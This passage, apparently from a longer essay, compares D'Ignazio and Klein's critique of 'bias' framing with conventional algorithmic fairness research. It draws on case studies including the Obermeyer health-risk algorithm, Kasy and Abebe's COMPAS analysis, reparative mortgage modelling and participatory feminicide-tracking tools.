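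Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that fully removing this disparity, by whatever means, would raise the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, about 29 in every 100 would go to different people. In a separate test, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to change the software's target to a mixture of cost and health. This reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

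Fairness researchers can draw a lot from this study, which has "racial bias" in its title and still traces the problem to unequal access to care, so the word did not hide the social cause. In a *Nature* comment that Stoyanovich and Wood assign to their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus go further and name systemic racism as the obstacle. The repair did not require ending that racism first, and it started from t = 0, since it sorted patients by how sick they are now. Treating equal need equally, with a better measure of need, would have reassigned more than a quarter of the places.

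D'Ignazio and Klein can point out that the fault began outside the software. The designers' choice to predict cost was reasonable, and the tool predicted it well, so it would have passed a routine test of accuracy. But someone who knew the history of American medicine would have had reason to distrust spending as a measure of need before seeing any results. The new target, a count of chronic conditions, may also reflect that history, because it can include only diagnosed conditions, and people with poor access to care probably have more undiagnosed ones. A better score also doesn't give anyone a nearby clinic or explain why Black patients are sicker.

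So the case supports equity as attending to people's present circumstances, including disadvantages that the data don't show. It doesn't directly support equity as making up for the past, which the admissions example requires. A hospital that gave a healthy Black patient priority over a sick white one to make up for earlier neglect would be following a different principle, one that few doctors would accept.

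### How D'Ignazio uses the word "bias"

D'Ignazio's best-known statement of the argument is the title of her 2022 essay in the *European Data Protection Law Review*, "The Urgency of Moving From Bias to Power". Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) had made a similar proposal in "Studying Up Machine Learning Data: Why Talk About Bias When We Mean Power?" Both titles suggest dropping the word "bias".

However, D'Ignazio kept using the word "bias" in interviews after *Data Feminism* came out. She told the Green European Journal that Amazon's hiring tool had a "built-in gender bias". This places the fault in a technical system, which the table is meant to discourage. She also told Mackereth and Drage that research on biased datasets was "fantastic", but insisted that understanding the root causes requires looking further back.

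Sometimes she keeps the word "bias" but attributes it to people rather than to algorithms. Talking to Carroll about face-recognition software, she said that the algorithm isn't really what is biased: "it is that we are biased". She had just said that the engineers never set out to discriminate, so she was not endorsing the theory of prejudiced individuals that she and Klein reject, although the quote alone could suggest it. In 2022 she told Tufts Now that data and algorithms "reflect our biases as a society". Bias in this sense belongs to a society's habits and institutions, which is close to what the table calls oppression.

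The abstract of her 2024 paper with Klein mentions "discriminatory, or otherwise oppressive systems". The word "otherwise" implies that discrimination is one form of oppression among several. On that view, an error rate can be evidence of oppression, and a system with equal error rates can still be oppressive.

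## How the critique compares with fairness research

D'Ignazio and Klein predict that data workers who start from the concept of oppression will take on different projects and work with different people. Several teams, including some of D'Ignazio's own, have tried this, so their work can be compared with ordinary fairness research.

### Other critics of the word "bias"

Other scholars have made similar objections, some of them before *Data Feminism* came out. Powles and Nissenbaum called bias a diversion in a 2018 essay. Miceli and colleagues quote their complaint that talk of bias keeps people from asking, "should we be building these systems at all?"

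In an essay for the research institute Data & Society, Kinjal Dave traces the term back to the writer Walter Lippmann, who in 1922 described stereotypes as distorted pictures in a person's mind. Dave argues that a word from individual psychology makes an algorithm sound like a prejudiced person, although schools, companies and governments use algorithms to carry out policy. But words can take on new meanings, and *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2020) defines biased language as language that creates or reinforces unequal power relations. The paper turns the principles of *Data Feminism* into a "bias-aware methodology" for research on language technology.

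Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues surveyed papers on "bias" in language technology in 2020. They found that many were vague about whom the measured behaviour would harm, and why. They also asked researchers to rethink the power relations between the people who build these systems and those affected by them.

Miceli and colleagues focus on the workers who label data. Many researchers treat these workers' opinions as a bias to remove, even though the workers follow instructions from managers and clients. Miceli and colleagues would rather study the managers and clients, an approach they call "studying up", a phrase from the anthropologist Laura Nader. They also discuss Facebook's "real name" policy, under which its software cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans in 2015 because their names didn't look real. More Indigenous names in the training data might have prevented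 this, but Facebook could have made that change without asking whether it needed the policy. Miceli and colleagues accept that removing bias sometimes reduces harm.

### Fair decisions that increase inequality

Kasy and Abebe state the contrast mathematically in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). Suppose an employer is choosing whom to hire, and W is 1 if an applicant is hired and 0 if not. M is the applicant's "merit", meaning whatever the employer cares about, such as productivity, and c is the cost of hiring someone. The employer tries to maximise the average of W × (M − c).

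Kasy and Abebe's main definition of fairness is predictive parity, the kind of measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. If A is the applicant's group, it requires that

E[M | W = 1, A = a] is the same for every group a.

The test requires that the people hired from each group be equally productive on average. If applicants are either productive or not, an employer who wants only profit and can tell them apart perfectly will hire exactly the productive ones. That employer passes the test automatically, whatever made the other applicants unproductive.

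To see what this leaves out, Kasy and Abebe add the outcome the applicant cares about, such as income. One of their examples has four equally common types of applicant. Members of the advantaged group start with an income of 1, members of the disadvantaged group start with 0, and a job adds 1. The government first pays the employer a subsidy of 1 for each disadvantaged person it hires, then abolishes the subsidy.

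| Applicant | Income with the subsidy | Income without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of income | 3/16 | 1/2 |

With the subsidy, the employer hires everyone except the unproductive advantaged applicant. All of its advantaged hires are productive but only half of its disadvantaged hires are, so the rule is unfair by this definition. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people, so the rule becomes fair, but the variance of income more than doubles.

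The example leaves out the cost of the subsidy. If the subsidy cost as much as a job pays and the four applicants split that cost equally, their incomes would be as close together as in the first column, but everyone except the last applicant would be poorer than in the second column. A smaller variance is therefore not always better, and someone still has to decide how much equality is worth.

Kasy and Abebe also apply their approach to COMPAS, using estimates of how a score above 4 affects a defendant's time in jail. They compare the actual scores with two alternatives. One lowers every Black defendant's score by a point and raises every white defendant's by a point, and the other predicts rearrest perfectly.

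| | Adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged Black defendants rearrested | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Flagged white defendants rearrested | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black defendants | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Average days in jail, white defendants | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Racial gap in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Interquartile range in days | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

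The actual scores come closer to predictive parity than the adjusted ones, yet the racial gap in jail time is almost twice as large under the actual scores. Under perfect prediction, the gap shrinks slightly by Kasy and Abebe's own figures, although they write that inequality between the races grows again. The difference between individuals does grow, with the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of defendants) rising from 25 days to 60. All the jail times depend on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics.

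They then suggest a way to measure power. In their model, a decision-maker gives each person a weight for how much that person's welfare counts. The decision-maker should help someone whenever the weight times the expected benefit is greater than the cost. An outsider who knows the costs and benefits can work backwards from the decisions to the weights. Suppose a place on a health programme costs $1,000, and a hospital rejects a patient who would have gained $4,000 worth of health but accepts one who gains $1,250. Its choices make sense only if a dollar of benefit counts for less than 25 cents when it goes to the first patient and more than 80 cents when it goes to the second.

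Kasy and Abebe's definition of power, like D'Ignazio's, doesn't require bad intentions. A hospital whose software wrongly uses spending to measure need would seem to put a low weight on Black patients even if nobody there had chosen to. But the weights show only who benefits from a rule. If a dictator and an elected council made identical decisions, the weights would be identical too. Kasy and Abebe think it matters who gets to choose the objective, but their formula can't show who does.

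### Reparative housing algorithms

*Beyond Fairness* (Lohia and colleagues, 2022) is an attempt to build something closer to what D'Ignazio and Klein want. D'Ignazio co-authored the paper, which was presented at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. It proposes "reparative algorithms", which are meant to help redress a past injustice as well as avoid adding a new one.

Wonyoung So and colleagues begin by comparing neighbourhoods that received the worst grade on redlining maps like Detroit's with others nearby. In the 1940s, the estimated ten-year return on a home was 16 to 20 percentage points lower in the worst-graded areas. The gap disappeared after the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and came back after the foreclosure crisis. The researchers warn that other differences between the neighbourhoods may explain part of the gap.

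Next they estimate what it would cost to help Black applicants get mortgages today. They trained a model on US mortgage applications from 2020, without using race or gender, to predict who would get a prime loan, meaning one with a relatively low interest rate. For each Black applicant the model turned down, they looked for a larger down payment or a lower monthly debt that would reverse the decision. For example, someone turned down for an $85,000 loan on a $100,000 house might be approved for $80,000, so $5,000 of help would be enough.

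The model turned down 41,830 Black applicants for conventional mortgages. Help with down payments or debts could have reversed the decision for 39,028 of them, at a cost of $891 million in down payments plus $3.6 million a month toward debts. The totals imply that about 21,600 people needed help with the down payment, at an average of $41,256, and about 17,600 needed help with debts, at an average of $205 a month.

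So and colleagues used the same method to evaluate a programme in Evanston, Illinois, that offers $25,000 for housing to Black people who lived there between 1919 and 1968 or whose ancestors did. In the surrounding county, putting $25,000 toward a down payment would have secured a prime loan for only 27% of the Black applicants whom the model refused a conventional mortgage. A city council could use that figure when setting the size of the grant.

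A normal fairness audit would test whether lenders treat similar applicants alike, while So and colleagues ask what it would take for more Black applicants to qualify. But they used ordinary bias measurement to choose what their model would predict. They chose prime loans instead of approvals because earlier studies had found that automated lenders approved similar white and non-white applicants at equal rates but charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more.

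The estimates are rough because the data contain no credit scores and leave out people who never applied. They also don't show what would happen to the racial wealth gap. *Race-neutral vs race-conscious* (So and D'Ignazio, 2023) addresses this by simulating special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. It finds that programmes with eligibility based on race, if available nationwide, would be two to three times as effective as existing types at closing the racial gap in housing wealth. The comparison is useful, but if existing programmes do little, one that is three times as effective could still leave most of the gap.

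It is also debatable whether better loans count as reparations. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, points out that philosophers disagree about what reparations are. Someone who thinks reparations should compensate people for a past wrong could object that a mortgage is still a debt.

### Counting feminicides

Fairness researchers usually start with an existing system. In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (2022), Harini Suresh, D'Ignazio and colleagues try to design one from the beginning with activists who keep their own records of feminicide, as María Salguero does in Mexico. The wider project draws on interviews with 41 activists and groups in 18 countries, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide*.

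D'Ignazio and her collaborators describe software that searches for news stories, uses machine learning to pick out those likely to be relevant, and groups stories about the same killing. It is meant to spare activists some of the time and distress of reading about violence all day. The project never aimed to replace them, and *Feminicide & machine learning* (2020) proposed only "partially automated detection". In a talk on gender statistics, D'Ignazio (2021) explained that groups define feminicide differently and that activists have deep expertise in verifying cases in their own areas. For many activists, recording the killings is also a way to remember the dead, so even a perfectly accurate program might not be a good substitute for their work.

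A tool like this still needs testing for bias. Comparing error rates would show whether it misses stories about Indigenous women more often than stories about white women, but it can't reveal killings that newspapers ignore. *Researchers recognize activists' work using data science to monitor and challenge feminicide* (2022) reports that the media often fail to cover murders of Black and Indigenous women. Suppose newspapers report 90 of 100 killings of white women and 50 of 100 killings of Indigenous women, and the software finds 80% of the reported cases in each group. Its error rates are equal, but activists would find 72 of the killings of white women and only 40 of the killings of Indigenous women. People who begin a project by asking whose deaths go uncounted are more likely to notice the missing 60.

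*Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up project in which activists, journalists and researchers labeled news stories about these killings for good practices and bad ones, such as blaming the victim. Companies usually give this kind of work to isolated, poorly paid workers who can't change the categories. The project's 79 participants, from 35 countries, could argue about the categories and added some that the research team had missed.

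They could not agree on one list for the whole world. Some newsrooms name victims to honour them, while in some Indigenous communities naming the dead is taboo. Translation also caused trouble, because "passionate outburst" became "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse killings. Gao and colleagues split the work by language and settled for "tactical consensus", an agreement good enough for a particular purpose and place. This worked better for the mostly Latin American Spanish speakers than for the English speakers, who came from all over the world. The process took months, when an ordinary labelling job might take a week. Gao and colleagues did not compare the results with conventional labels, so it is unclear whether the extra effort produced a better dataset. Some participants doubted that an AI tool was needed at all.

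### The case for measuring bias

Fairness researchers can reply that a measured gap gives people something definite to dispute and repair. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini showed this in a 2019 follow-up to the audit of face-analysis software. All three companies named in the original audit had released new versions, which cut error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Lawyers can also use such gaps as evidence in some American discrimination cases.

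Algorithms may also be easier to examine than people. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in 2018 that an investigator can change one detail of an application, run the program again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do that with a manager, who may not know why she rejected someone. This advantage depends on access to the program, which a company can easily withhold, as Northpointe did by keeping its formula secret.

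Some strong critics of technical fixes still want audits. Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses argue that "debiasing" lets technology companies decide what counts as discrimination. But their recommendations, summarised in EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, include shifting attention from debiasing to independent bias audits.

Another problem for D'Ignazio and Klein is that analysing power doesn't settle which of two systems to choose, since both might come from the same company and affect the same people. When So and D'Ignazio compared credit programmes, they estimated how much each would reduce a racial gap. Their concern with power explains why they picked the gap in housing wealth rather than the gap in loan approvals, but they still needed numbers to choose between the programmes, as other researchers do.

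### Measuring trust and shared power

*Data Feminism* proposes its own measures of success. Besides trust and power-sharing, D'Ignazio and Klein would look at whether institutions and communities learn from each other, how much the work changes them, and whether it inspires them to do more together.

In a survey by Gao and colleagues, every respondent agreed that the project had taught them something relevant to their own work, with an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. But the survey doesn't show whether newspapers now write better about murdered women.

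Trust is an especially weak measure, judging by a study that D'Ignazio co-wrote. For *Come to us first* (2024), Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people from charities, government services and other organisations that had worked with technical teams on 14 "AI for social good" projects. Many had expected a working product, but only two projects had been deployed, with some still under way. The interviewees often kept believing in the projects anyway, so a team could score well on trust without delivering anything.

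Power-sharing is a better measure if it refers to particular decisions. Lin and colleagues found that technical teams and funders often pushed the organisations' goals aside, and the interviewees wanted to help lead projects from the start. An evaluator could check who chose the problem, who controlled the budget and who could stop the work. Even Gao and colleagues would score lower on this measure. They set the pay for the people labelling articles without consulting them, because they thought their budget and administrative rules left participants little influence. That is understandable, but pay is one of the first things workers would want a say in.

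Measures like these can't replace error rates. A trusting relationship between developers and local charities does little to help a defendant whom a court wrongly labels as dangerous.

### How fairness research has changed

Some prominent fairness researchers now share much of D'Ignazio's dissatisfaction. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He wants researchers to study the organisations and politics around the algorithm. Others have borrowed the feminist idea of intersectionality to test for bias against combined groups such as Black women, though critics find this use narrow and mostly technical (Vethman, 2025).

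Research on language models has also moved away from the assumption that fairness means identical treatment. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues tested ten models on a benchmark of 16,000 questions about when it is right to distinguish between groups. For instance, the American military draft applies to men but not women, and a model that ignores the difference gets the law wrong. They found that existing methods for reducing bias could make models worse at recognizing when such distinctions are right. The idea behind the benchmark is close to what D'Ignazio and Klein call equity.

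Ben Green's book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026) comes closest to a practical alternative. Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan, contrasts "algorithmic formalism", the usual way of teaching and doing data science, with a method of judging algorithms by their real-world effects. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, he explains that a tool can do well on accuracy and fairness and still fail because its users misunderstand it or don't want the information.

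He learned this on a project in Memphis, where his team built a model to predict which run-down properties needed investment. The website stopped working soon after the team handed it over because the city didn't have the staff to maintain it, and the city couldn't afford to repair or demolish the properties. A fairness audit of the predictions would have missed both problems, and an analysis of the designers' privilege might have too. Before building anything, the team could have found these problems by asking city officials what they would be able to do with the predictions.
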